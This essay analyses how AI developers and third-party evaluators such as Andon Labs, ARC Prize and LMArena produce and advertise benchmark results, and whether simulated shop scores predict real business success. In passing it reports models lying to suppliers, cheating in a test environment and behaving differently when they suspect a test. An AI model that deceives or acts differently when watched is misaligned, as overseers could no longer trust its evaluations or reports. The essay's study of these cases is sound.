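xAI's model card for Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, lists several tests that the model lost. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, which gives agents tasks on a computer's command line, it scored 26.0% against 43.5% for Claude Opus 5, according to Owen's *Grok 4.6 Scores 26% and 88% on the Same Benchmark Line* (2026). Musk's posts that month promoted a first place on the coding test CursorBench and a tie for first on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 tops CursorBench at $2.81 per task, far below rivals* (2026) shows. OpenAI's launch charts for GPT-6.2 in November were also "somewhat selected," as Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), and some of them showed only OpenAI models.

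The same model card also provides the best objection, since xAI published the losses in it. Developers also cited Vending-Bench for three models that were not in first place. Evaluators can therefore get their results into a model card without flattering the model, but a mediocre result is less likely to get an executive's post or a place on stage.

### What is a citation worth?

Andon Labs had a major customer before anyone cited its vending test, Vending-Bench. Its founders told Latent Space that they built evaluation tools, set up a server and let Anthropic use the tools for free until it decided they were worth paying for. Hardly anyone noticed Vending-Bench when it came out in February 2025. It first spread around Easter, when a stranger posted about it, months before the Grok 4 livestream. The founders call Claude's message to the FBI the headline story of that version, and no developer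 would have used that story to promote a model.

Still, a launch can bring business, such as the vending machine that xAI got soon after its livestream. When the podcast's hosts asked how other evaluators could attract developers, Backlund advised building a new, useful test that is hard to max out and ranks more advanced models above weaker ones. If it gets attention, he said, "probably some lab will be interested."

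That is sound advice, because a test that ranks models at random is useless. But an evaluator who follows it will tend to keep the tests that new models win and drop the ones they do badly on. Some of the dropped tests may have revealed a real weakness.

Developers also control early access. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the AI critic Gary Marcus complained in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that enthusiasts had gotten an advance look and skeptics had not, which he called "a sound marketing strategy." The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds reasoning tests, is a good counterexample to this pattern. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, it reported scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's model and 0.18% for Anthropic's, and it published recordings of their failures. It still had results for GPT-6 Astra ready on launch day.

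Evaluators also have reasons not to flatter. A developer that pays for a test of dangerous capabilities wants to hear about problems before its customers do. A first-place ranking is worth less to a developer once people suspect that the evaluator gives it to whoever pays. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (The Next Web) reports that Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra 61 on its Intelligence Index, the same score as the model it replaced. Two months later, OpenAI included a newer version of that index in its GPT-6.2 charts.

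### Flattering every model

A setup can favor one model over its rivals, or it can make all the models tested look good. Rivals have no reason to object to the second kind, because it doesn't distort the ranking.

Andon Labs' founders see it as an advantage that a score in dollars has no upper limit. They told Latent Space that on a percentage test, the gap between 92 and 93 may be just noise, and no model can score above 100. A score without a limit lets each new generation of models set a record, which gives developers something to announce.

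Some of those records will be luck. If an evaluator tests *n* equally good models one after another, and ties are impossible, the expected number of records is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*

For 20 models, this comes to about 3.6 records, including the first model's, which is automatic. The models on Vending-Bench have improved, so most of its records probably reflect progress. But dollar scores are noisy too, and beating the record by a few hundred dollars may mean as little as a rise from 92% to 93%.

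Simulated customers buy a limited number of drinks in a simulated year, so there is a maximum profit, even if nobody has calculated it. The claim that there is no ceiling is therefore true only of the scoring scale. The best models earn far less than the $63,000 Andon Labs estimates for a strong human strategy, so models could still set many more records.

A test with a maximum score can quickly lose its value as advertising. In September, OpenAI featured ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's newest test, in the opening of its GPT-6 Astra launch post. By November, models from Anthropic and Google had scored above 97%. GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100% that month, but Mowshowitz's list of OpenAI's launch charts doesn't include the test.

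### Who makes the choices?

Pressure on evaluators matters only for the decisions they control, and developers make several of the most useful ones themselves.

| Choice | Usually made by | How it can flatter |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Evaluator | Gemini had a growing map in *Pokémon* and Claude did not |
| Effort setting | Either | Claude Opus 4.8 earned more at "high" than at "max" |
| Step limit | Evaluator | Grok 4 got more selling days than Opus 4 |
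| Statistic | Both | Grok 4 led by average and Gemini 3 Pro by worst run |
| Comparison models | Developer | Some of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 charts show no rivals |
| Timing | Both | A result that comes out after the launch misses the launch post |
| What goes unpublished | Both | A developer can test several versions and announce the best |

A developer can therefore get a flattering launch chart from a neutral evaluator. To show that launches influence evaluators, one would need to examine the scaffold, the step limit, and the evaluator's choice of statistic and publication rules.

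### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into simple two-dimensional games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and uses the median number of actions among those who completed each level as the baseline.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026. OpenAI blamed the scaffold, which ARC Prize calls a harness. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also deleted the oldest part. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that OpenAI turned on two settings from its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and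 the other, compaction, summarizes old history instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output.

Five days earlier, Claude Opus 5 had set the official ARC-AGI-3 record with 30.2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the two models' scores, but Sol's came from the public games and Opus's from a hidden set. The two sets are not interchangeable, since Sol got 13.3% on one and 7.8% on the other with the official scaffold. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that ARC Prize reports records only on hidden tasks to limit the advantage of models that have trained on the public ones.

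ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet largely accepted the complaint. In a response that The Decoder quoted, he ruled out scaffolds made for the benchmark but said general settings "available to all API users" were fair. He acknowledged that using different settings for different developers could create a parity problem, which he thought acceptable if the evaluator reported the settings and the cost. He also mentioned "a lot of back and forth with OpenAI" about how to test its models.

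Five weeks after OpenAI's post, ARC Prize published two sets of scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard version gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's features to preserve hidden reasoning and summarize long histories. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard version and 99.9% with the adapter.

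Other developers' models also do much better with the adapter, as these scores from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) and ARC Prize's *Results* show:

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Fable 5.2 by about 2 points with the adapter and trails it by about 11 without the adapter, so OpenAI and Anthropic could each truthfully claim first place.

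OpenAI used the higher number for GPT-6 Astra, writing in its launch post that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score." Many articles then compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard scaffold. The Next Web admitted making this mistake. On the Standard scaffold, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement. The Next Web also reported that the draft OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave the score as 98.6%. That matches Astra's adapter score at "max" effort, while 99.9% comes from "high" effort and is the best of the six levels ARC Prize tried. The difference is small, but the launch post reported only one score from a table of twelve.

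### Is the adapter flattering or fair?

There is a strong case for the adapter. Customers can use the same features, and the adapter run cost less than the Standard one at every effort level, so the higher score did not come from more computing. The Standard version also produced an odd result. Astra scored 35.2% there with reasoning switched off and only 17.5% at "low" effort, although a little reasoning should not lower a model's score on a clean measure of reasoning. Each score comes from a single run, so chance may explain part of the drop.

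The case for the Standard version is that deciding what to remember is part of the task. ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter does some of that work for the model, and with it the leading models score so close together that the test can barely distinguish them. Third-party software can have the same effect. Strands Agents, which makes such software, reported 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its own scaffold, compared with the official 30.16%. Outsiders can access only the public games, so the two scores are presumably not directly comparable, but a difference in games is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

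These events fit the argument that evaluators drift toward flattering setups. OpenAI objected to ARC Prize's setup, ARC Prize partly agreed, and OpenAI's next flagship launch featured a nearly perfect score. But ARC Prize kept the old setup, printed both scores in the same table and declined to endorse OpenAI's claim that the model was a general intelligence. Careful readers lose nothing when an evaluator adds a second score, but the developer can then choose which score to advertise.

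ARC Prize could present its results more clearly. It lists one ARC-AGI-3 figure per model, so Opus 5's 30.16% from the Standard version appears in the same column as GPT-6.2's 100% from the adapter.

ARC Prize accepts donations and computing credits from AI developers, but its testing policy says that donors can't influence its methods or delay results. Staff and board members with a personal interest in a developer must stay out of decisions about it. For a model tested before release, the foundation promises to publish results within 30 days of the release. These rules are strong, but the foundation hasn't followed another part of the policy, which caps the cost of a run at $10,000. All twelve Astra runs cost more, from $17,332 to $49,791. This didn't necessarily favor OpenAI, but waiving the cap can give a developer an advantage.

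### The Kimi K2 rerun

Andon Labs faced a similar question with Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. It first ran the model through another company's service, then repeated the test through Moonshot's own after a suggestion that this would improve tool calling, Diakov reported for Aigazine. The new result beat the human's score and made Kimi K2 Thinking the best open model on Vending-Bench.

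A rerun like this can be a fair correction. If the hosting company garbles an agent's tool calls so that it cannot place orders, the agent will fail even if the model is good, and the test will measure the host instead. The correction is more convincing if the evaluator can show the fault in the logs, without relying on the low score as proof, and if customers can buy the working version. Andon Labs also showed both results in the same chart, which is important.

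The two open models that the chart compares with Kimi K2, Qwen3 and gpt-oss-120b, need the same treatment. If they also ran through outside hosts with similar faults, Kimi K2's first place would partly reflect the repair.

Reruns can inflate scores even when nothing was wrong. Suppose an evaluator repeats a test only when the first result is below the model's true average, and then keeps the second result whatever it is. If results follow a bell curve with standard error σ, the expected bonus is

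½ × √(2/π) × σ ≈ 0.4σ

With a standard error of $1,000, this rule would add about $400 to the expected score. That gain disappears if the evaluator decides on reruns without looking at the score. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy call repeating an evaluation under different conditions until the number improves "benchmaxxing". The Next Web quoted them after Fortune found that OpenAI had changed five metrics in its GPT-6 Astra post after publishing it. Some of the changes favored Anthropic's models. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI said that scores routinely shift in the final hours before a launch.

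### LMArena and FrontierMath

The best-documented complaint about an evaluator's rules concerns LMArena, which ranks chatbots by votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a few large developers could test several private versions of a model there and choose which one to make public. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

If all 27 versions had been equally good, the top one would have scored about two standard errors above their true level by luck alone. New votes after a release can remove this luck, but not the advantage a developer gets from trying many versions and finding the one whose style voters like best.

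LMArena disputed parts of the study, saying that it had been open about pre-release testing and that a developer who submits more models is not treating others unfairly. It promised to change how it chooses which models people see. Earlier in April 2025, it had tightened its policies after Meta advertised a high rank for a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, which was not the version Meta released. The private tests show that an evaluator's rules can favor its largest participants, but LMArena may not have adopted the rules for that purpose, since developers have good reasons to try out unfinished models with real users.

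OpenAI paid Epoch AI to create FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but Epoch AI did not disclose this until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a score of about 25% for its o3 model. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, though Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open, but said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure. It later described OpenAI's access in detail and held back some problems for independent testing.

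In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released, and it scored about 10%. This did not prove the earlier score false, because the model version, scaffold and set of problems differed. But Epoch AI was willing to publish a figure that embarrassed OpenAI, its funder. The damage came from keeping the funding secret, because readers in December 2024 could not take it into account.

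OpenAI still features FrontierMath and claimed that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on its hardest tier. After the Astra launch, OpenAI changed some numbers, including Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score, which went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%.

### Is Cursor a third party?

CursorBench tests how well models handle realistic work in Cursor, a program for writing code with AI. SpaceX, which also owns xAI, had bought Cursor by the time Musk promoted Grok 4.6's first place on the benchmark. Cursor was therefore no longer a third party under a definition based on ownership.

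The two companies had also developed the model together. Owen reports, citing the model card, that Grok 4.6 received extra training on anonymized data from Cursor's users and that Cursor ran the test itself. Such training can make a model more useful in Cursor without teaching it the test's answers, but it also makes the score a poor guide to how the model will do elsewhere.

Grok 4.6 won narrowly, scoring 70.8% at its "xhigh" effort setting, compared with 70.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 70.0% for Opus 5. At "high," the setting xAI used for most other comparisons in the card, it scored 69.9% and would have come third. Grok's price is a better selling point, since it cost $2.81 per task, about a sixth of Fable 5's $17.32.

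xAI disclosed the collaboration, the training data and who ran the test. Musk's one-line post mentioned the effort setting but none of the rest. Cursor's interests are also mixed, since programmers use rival models in its software and would notice if the rankings didn't match their experience.

Andon Labs is a "third-party" evaluator in that none of the developers it ranks owns it, but it gets most of its income from them. A reader who learns only that a test was "third-party" can't tell whether the developers pay the evaluator.

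### What Andon Labs did

Andon Labs has used one plain scaffold for all models. Its founders told The Cognitive Revolution that they wanted to measure the models, not to get the best performance out of them. They avoided calling the scaffold perfectly neutral, and said on Latent Space that a long prompt might accidentally suit one model better than another for reasons people don't understand. They also liked the idea of letting each model write its own prompt, but found that models were still bad at building their own tools.

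Cost discourages evaluators from adjusting the setup often, because after each change they have to run every model again to keep the scores comparable. The founders said they would ideally never change a test after making it.

Andon Labs replaced Vending-Bench 1, which Grok 4 had led and xAI had advertised. It told Latent Space that the test's scaffold no longer resembled the ones people were using, and that it lacked prompt caching, a way to avoid paying full price for text that a model has already processed. On the new test, Grok 4 did worse than a Claude model it had beaten on the old one. This counts against the idea that Andon Labs protects results that developers have promoted.

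The replacement test came out on the day Google launched Gemini 3 Pro, in time for Google to announce a first place. Grok 4 still had the highest average on the old test, so the change gave Google a better headline. The timing may look suspicious, though the founders had acknowledged in August that the old message limit complicated the comparison, and the new test's fixed year was an obvious remedy. A joint release would also have suited both companies even if the test had not changed.

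Andon Labs has also published unflattering findings about its customers' models, including Claude's lies to suppliers and the poor earnings of Opus 4.8. These findings are its best evidence of independence, but it also benefits from them, because stories about misbehaving shopkeepers attract attention, as the FBI story did. An evaluator that depends partly on such stories could be tempted to design tests that provoke bad behavior, which would hurt developers. Andon Labs' instruction to do "whatever it takes" could also be criticized for provoking bad behavior.

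### Plausible, but not shown for Vending-Bench

Launches do give evaluators an incentive to choose flattering setups, and the LMArena and FrontierMath cases show that relationships with developers can affect an evaluator's rules and what it tells the public. The ARC-AGI-3 case comes closest to showing that a developer's complaint changed a setup, but the complaint had merit and the original score remained available. It is plausible that launches have pushed Andon Labs toward flattering setups for Vending-Bench, but there is no good evidence that it changed the test to please a developer.

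One could compare how Andon Labs responds when paying customers and other developers report similar faults, including how often it repeats the test for each group and how often it publishes the new results when they are worse. Counting how many changes raised scores would not settle the question, because a broken tool rarely helps an agent, so honest repairs usually raise scores too.

Answering this question would require a dated log of every run, complaint and setup change, including unpublished results. It would also require the contracts, to show who paid for the runs and whether a developer could read, delay or block a report. Without the unpublished runs, a preference for customers could go unnoticed even if the public leaderboard were perfectly consistent.

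## Does a high score carry over to real business?

Even a neutral evaluator can't tell from a model's success in a simulated shop whether it can run a real one. Developers have encouraged customers to assume it can, as xAI did with Grok 4 and Google with Gemini 3 Pro. Few trials have tested that assumption with real money, and most of the agents in them lost money.

### How good is the best simulated shopkeeper?

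Gemini 4 Carbon has the top score in Vending-Bench 2, $16,484. That is about a quarter of the $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a good strategy could earn. Andon Labs bases its estimate on $206 a day for 302 days, which comes to $62,212. The other 63 days of the year are presumably the time a good player needs to find the right products and suppliers.

The estimate of $206 a day is the weakest part. Carbon gained about $44 a day over the year. On the first version of the test, Grok 4 sold about 14 items a day and made less than a dollar of profit on each. At that volume, an agent would need a profit of nearly $15 per item to reach $206. The estimate therefore depends on much more valuable goods, much cheaper supplies, many more sales, or some combination.

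Smaller changes also lower the total, to about $50,000 if the player needed 120 days to find the strategy and to about $31,000 if the daily profit were half as high. Carbon would already have reached roughly half of the lower figure. In each case a good player would still beat every model by a wide margin, but nobody has played the game that well. The one human run on record, from the old test, ended at $844. A few experienced shopkeepers could settle whether a person can play that well, but each run would take 3,000 to 6,000 messages, or 50 to 100 hours at a minute per message.

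### Costs that the simulation leaves out

In the simulation, a vending agent pays $2 a day for its location, or $730 a year. Andon Labs gives it free storage space and tools that stock the machine from storage with no labor charge. For its real office machines, Andon Labs charges the agent a fee when it asks for help with ordering or restocking.

If each restocking visit cost $25 and the machine needed two a week, restocking would add $2,600 a year. With the $810 in computing fees for a run by GPT-6 Astra, the extra costs would come to $3,410, or 23% of what Astra gained, so the business would still be profitable. Astra's gain would not cover the wages of a staffed shop, though, since one employee working eight hours at $20 an hour costs $160 a day, about four times Astra's average daily gain.

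### Office machines, a shop and a café

Anthropic called a real shop the "logical next step" after Vending-Bench, and in June 2025 it described one in its own office, run by Claude Sonnet 3.7. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average in the original paper, so the shop didn't test the simulation's top scorer. None of Andon Labs' office machines had made a meaningful profit by late August.

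The second phase of Anthropic's experiment went better. CalcSnippets' *Project Vend’s Phase Two Is What Happens When You Let an AI* reports that discounts fell by about 80% after Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive. On one day the business took in $408.75, more than double its target. But for the third quarter it had reached $2,649.20 of its $15,000 goal, or 18%. Promoters and critics of the model could each quote the figure that suits them. Both figures are revenue, so neither shows whether the business made a profit.

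In December 2025, an AI-run vending machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom gave its stock away. Vending-Bench does not test for this kind of failure. A formula determines what its simulated customers buy, and although some customers in the second version demand refunds, none argue that the snacks should be free. Journalists are probably harder on such a machine than most customers, but any real shop will have a few customers who try to get things for free.

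Andon Labs expanded to larger premises in 2026. In San Francisco it opened Andon Market, which Latent Space describes as a physical store fully run by AI. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that the company also leased a café in Stockholm and handed it to an agent named Mona. According to the news tracker Distill Intelligence, Mona generated 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales, about $5,000, and lost money on one event that it accepted for the exposure. The word "boomed" is hard to justify from sales alone, because a café also pays for rent, staff and ingredients, and could have made a healthy profit or a heavy loss on those sales.

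### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

At the end of November 2026, Andon Labs ran a more controlled trial, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which three models invented businesses and competed to make the most profit in the real world. Each model started five businesses, with $1,000 for each. Every business got a bank account, a debit card, card payments, web hosting, a browser and email (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and the sale of anything a customer could get by asking a chatbot, and they required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours.

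All 15 businesses lost money:

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Revenue per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $697.91 | $203 | $0.41 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $0.09 |

The last column assumes each loss equals spending minus revenue. It reverses the order of the top two and is arguably the better measure of business skill. Astra finished first because it spent little, and an agent that did nothing would have beaten all three by losing nothing. Astra also turned away paying customers because it read the delivery rule too literally, and it asked for human help 21 times.

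Fable came closer to running a business. It relied entirely on Google ads to sell permit reports to builders and printed programs for funerals. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on its ads bought something, compared with a typical 4% for businesses run by humans. At 4%, the same advertising would have brought in about $1,640, almost enough to cover the $1,711 Fable spent, provided the extra orders cost little to fill. Each model had only five businesses, and the funeral business alone accounted for half of Fable's losses, so the gap between Astra and Fable could easily be due to chance.

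The losses exclude computing costs, so the full losses were larger. But the short trial makes the result look worse, because new businesses usually spend money before they earn any. A vending agent would probably also show a loss after 77 hours, since it has to buy stock and wait days for delivery. Andon Labs concluded that the best models can't yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close. A three-day trial is better evidence that they can't yet do it than that they are getting close.

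None of the three had led the simulation. Fable 5.2 reportedly ranked twelfth, Google's table for Neon has no Vending-Bench row, and the version of Astra that placed second was the earlier GPT-6 one.

GPT-5.6 Sol allows a closer comparison because it has both run a real business and received a published simulation score. It averaged $9,619 on Vending-Bench 2, which put it fourth in September. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, it received a working iPhone app, $350 and 24 hours to grow the business. It gained five users and no revenue. The test cost $447, of which only $99.50 came out of the agent's accounts.

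Bottleneck Labs then gave seven models $300 each and three days to make as much money as possible. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that they earned nothing. Almost every agent chose to sleep most of the time, and one slept for more than 40 hours straight. Together they spent about $360 on purchases and $2,800 on computing, or $400 per agent. By comparison, a simulated year costs $104 with GPT-6 Sol.

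Unlike a vending machine, which has passers-by, these businesses had to find all their customers. GPT-5.6 Sol spent much of its day trying and failing to find a way to reach people. Its vending score could be a fair measure of how well it orders stock and sets prices but almost no guide to whether it can find customers.

### When the model has read about the test

Vending-Bench is now famous enough that models learn about it in training. This could raise a score without any gain in business skill. Anyone who knows the sales formula knows that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. Take the drink from the earlier example, with a reference price of $2.00 and an elasticity of −2. Its sales reach zero at $3.00, and the most profitable price lies halfway between that and what the agent paid:

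best price = (price at which sales reach zero + cost per item) ÷ 2

If the drink costs $1.00, the agent should charge $2.00. It doesn't know the reference price or the elasticity in advance, but apart from random noise and changes in the season and the weather, it can estimate the demand line from sales at two different prices. Two prices aren't enough to estimate how real customers will respond.

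A model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research couldn't rule out that this explained part of Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rate of deception.

Claude Fable 5.2 seems to have had both problems in November 2026. It remembered Backlund and Petersson's paper, suspected traps and placed small orders, yet it scored low, averaging $9,628.48. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reported that the model led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index that month with a score of 65. The index combines nine sets of tests.

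Andon Labs thinks the model's caution only partly explains its low score. According to 新智元's summary of Andon Labs' post, Fable 5.2 also bargained weakly, paid about 40% extra for the same goods and had trouble keeping track of things. The model's suspicions were partly correct, since Andon Labs publicly describes the test as including dishonest suppliers, bankruptcies and refund demands. A sensible manager who expected these problems might also place small orders.

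Other comparisons weaken the explanation. Fable 5.2 earned 78% more than the $5,422 Andon Labs measured for Fable 5.1 in September. Claude Opus 4.6 set a record even though, as Claude World noted, its plans referred to "in-game time". Fable 5.2's twelfth place is also uncertain, because it finished only $9 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score has a margin of error of $1,338.

There is better evidence that Fable 5.2 changes its behavior in tests of honesty. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the model cheated in 34% of attempts in an environment that tempts it to do so. Adding one sentence that told the model the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior cut this to 7%. The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The post calls these results very tentative, and they come from a single environment.

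Anthropic found a similar pattern in Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from its automated behavior audit, signs inside the model suggested that it treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But Anthropic's system card gives little or no estimate of how the behavior changed or by how much, which a customer needs to know to adjust a score. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains about this omission.

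In Make Me a Million-Bench, which used real money, Fable 5.2 spent about $342 per business, more than either rival. The newer version of Astra, the model that placed second in the simulation, spent almost nothing. Buying ads is different from buying soda, so this doesn't prove that Fable's caution in the simulation came from suspecting a test. But a model's willingness to take risks in the simulation may be a poor predictor of how it will spend a real budget.

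Andon Labs could test this by running Fable 5.2 many times with its usual prompt and many times with an added sentence saying that the business is a simulation. If the added sentence made the orders shrink and the score fall, suspicion would be a likely cause. If nothing changed, either suspicion has little effect or the model was already certain that the business was simulated, and its notes should help show which.

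### Do other simulated shops agree?

If Vending-Bench measures a general skill at running a business, other simulations should rank models in a similar order. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation that charges for more of the physical work than Vending-Bench does. A single agent manages 20 vending machines and a shared warehouse for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan. Each visit to a machine costs 35 yuan, rent is 4 yuan a day per machine, and unsold goods expire. The score is cash plus unexpired stock valued at cost.

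The simulation also includes a competitor that isn't an AI model. It is a fixed program that uses an inventory rule from the 1950s, which weighs the cost of running out against the cost of having goods left over:

chance of meeting all demand = profit lost per missed sale ÷ (profit lost per missed sale + cost per leftover item)

If a missed sale loses $1.00 and a leftover item costs $0.25, the rule is to stock enough to meet all demand 80% of the time. The program estimates demand from the last 30 days, restocks weekly, and adjusts prices by trial.

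It beat four of the five AI models:

| Contestant | Final assets (thousand yuan) | Asset growth per dollar of computing (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 1,117 |
| Fixed program | 211 | Not applicable |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 7,023 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 31,010 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 3,235 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 1,920 |

All five models made a profit in each of their three runs, so they would all look like competent managers in a launch chart that left out the fixed program. Customers would not see that a conventional program would have done better than four of them, with no fees for running a language model.

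Claude Sonnet 5.5 is the only one of the five models with a Vending-Bench 2 score given here ($11,165), so there is too little data to calculate a correlation. Related models allow a rough comparison. On Vending-Bench 2, GPT-6 Sol beat Sonnet 5.5, which beat GLM-5.3. In AutoVend, a newer version of Sol also came first, but GLM-5.3-Flash beat Sonnet 5.5.

In AutoVend, Sonnet 5.5 wasted very little stock and set prices well, but its machines were empty on a quarter of machine-days, sometimes while the right goods were in the warehouse. Fable 5.2's small orders look similar. Perhaps some Claude models understock whether or not they suspect a test.

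AutoVend is better grounded in real data than Vending-Bench, which gets its price elasticities from GPT-4o. Shi and colleagues built its simulated customers from 220,128 real sales and tested them against eight weeks of held-back sales. Simulated total volume was within 0.7% of actual volume, but the errors for individual machines in individual weeks added up to 47% of sales. The researchers chose the customers' price sensitivity themselves and did not check it against data, so a price that an agent finds profitable in AutoVend may be profitable only in the simulation.

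Several other benchmarks simulate different kinds of shop. RetailBench simulates a supermarket, MerchantBench and StoreBench an online store each, and E-Commerce Bench up to four online stores. According to Shi and colleagues, StoreBench and Vending-Bench are the only two of these that don't use real commercial data. To find out whether these simulations give similar results, someone would have to run the same models at the same settings in each.

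### What would justify the advertised inference?

Agreement between simulations would still not be enough, because they could share the same blind spots. The direct test is to take a group of models, measure each one's simulated score and its profit in a real business, and calculate the correlation ρ between them. If both measures roughly follow bell curves, the chance that the model with the higher score also earns more in reality is

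½ + arcsin(ρ) ÷ π

with the angle in radians. Without any correlation this is 50%, a coin toss. It rises to 67% at a correlation of 0.5, 75% at 0.7 and 86% at 0.9. A correlation of about 0.7 seems a reasonable minimum for a company that wants to choose a model by its vending score, since the company would then choose the better of two models three times out of four.

Three models are far too few to show that a high score carries over to real business, because two rankings of three models agree perfectly by chance one time in six. With ten models, a rank correlation needs to be about 0.65 to pass the usual 5% test for chance. The models should also come from the same few months, because newer models tend to do better at almost everything. Two unrelated tests would appear to agree if they compared models from 2024 with models from 2026.

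Noise makes a real connection look weaker:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the simulation × reliability of the real trial)

Reliability here means how strongly two repetitions of the same test correlate. If reliability is 0.8 for the simulation and 0.5 for a short real trial, even a perfect relationship between what they measure would produce a correlation of only 0.63. A weak correlation based on a few three-day businesses would therefore not prove that the simulation is useless.

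A correlation between simulated and real results would show only that models with higher scores tend to do better in business. The simulation could rank ten models perfectly even if all ten lost money in real business. To claim that a model can run a business, a developer would need to show that models above a certain score usually make a profit after paying for rent, wages and computing.

Such a study is affordable. If ten models each ran five real businesses for three days, the 50 businesses would lose about $9,000 in total at the average loss in Make Me a Million-Bench, and would use about $20,000 of computing at Bottleneck Labs' rate. Three months would give the businesses a fairer chance to recover their starting costs, but the computing would then cost about $600,000.

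## What rules apply when a developer advertises a test result?

Advertising law covers AI launches and requires a developer to have good evidence for a test claim before publishing it. In the United States, the main rules come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices. No regulator or court is known to have ruled on an agent experiment that a developer cited in a launch, so how the law applies to such a claim is partly a matter of judgment. The organizations that run computer-performance tests have much more specific rules about what an advertiser must print beside a score, but evaluators of AI agents have adopted few of them.

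### Evidence before the claim

In a policy statement attached to one of its decisions, the FTC (1984) said that advertisers need a "reasonable basis" for every objective claim before an ad runs. The amount of evidence needed depends on the type of claim and product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting the evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field think is reasonable.

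If an ad cites evidence, with a phrase such as "tests prove" or "studies show," the FTC expects the company to have at least the support it advertises. xAI made this kind of claim when it said Grok 4 averaged $4,694.15 over five runs, and those runs did take place. Its comparison with "humans" has weaker support, because Andon Labs had tested only one person.

An advertiser also needs evidence for what a reasonable reader would infer from the ad. Someone who sees $4,694.15 next to $2,077.41 may well infer that both models had the same amount of time to earn money. xAI had no evidence for that, since Grok 4 had two and a half times as many days. xAI could reply that both models had the same number of messages, which is also a kind of equal treatment. An FTC case would probably depend on how ordinary customers understood the comparison and whether it was likely to affect their choice of model.

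Companies don't need evidence for puffery, which is a boast too vague for a reasonable buyer to take as fact. "Dominates," xAI's word for Grok 4's performance, would probably count as puffery on its own. But a boast can become a factual claim when specific comparisons surround it. In *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery by itself but became misleading in ads that compared the two chains' sauce and dough. Papa John's still won, because Pizza Hut had not shown that the claim affected what people bought. xAI put "dominates" in the same sentence as its dollar figures, so a court might treat the word as part of a factual claim.

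The FTC judges an advertiser by the evidence it had when it made the claim. Later evidence can persuade the agency not to bring a case, but a company that had no reasonable basis when the ad ran has still broken the law. By the same logic, Grok 4's poor result on Vending-Bench 2 in November 2025 would not show that xAI lacked evidence in July.

### The Workado case

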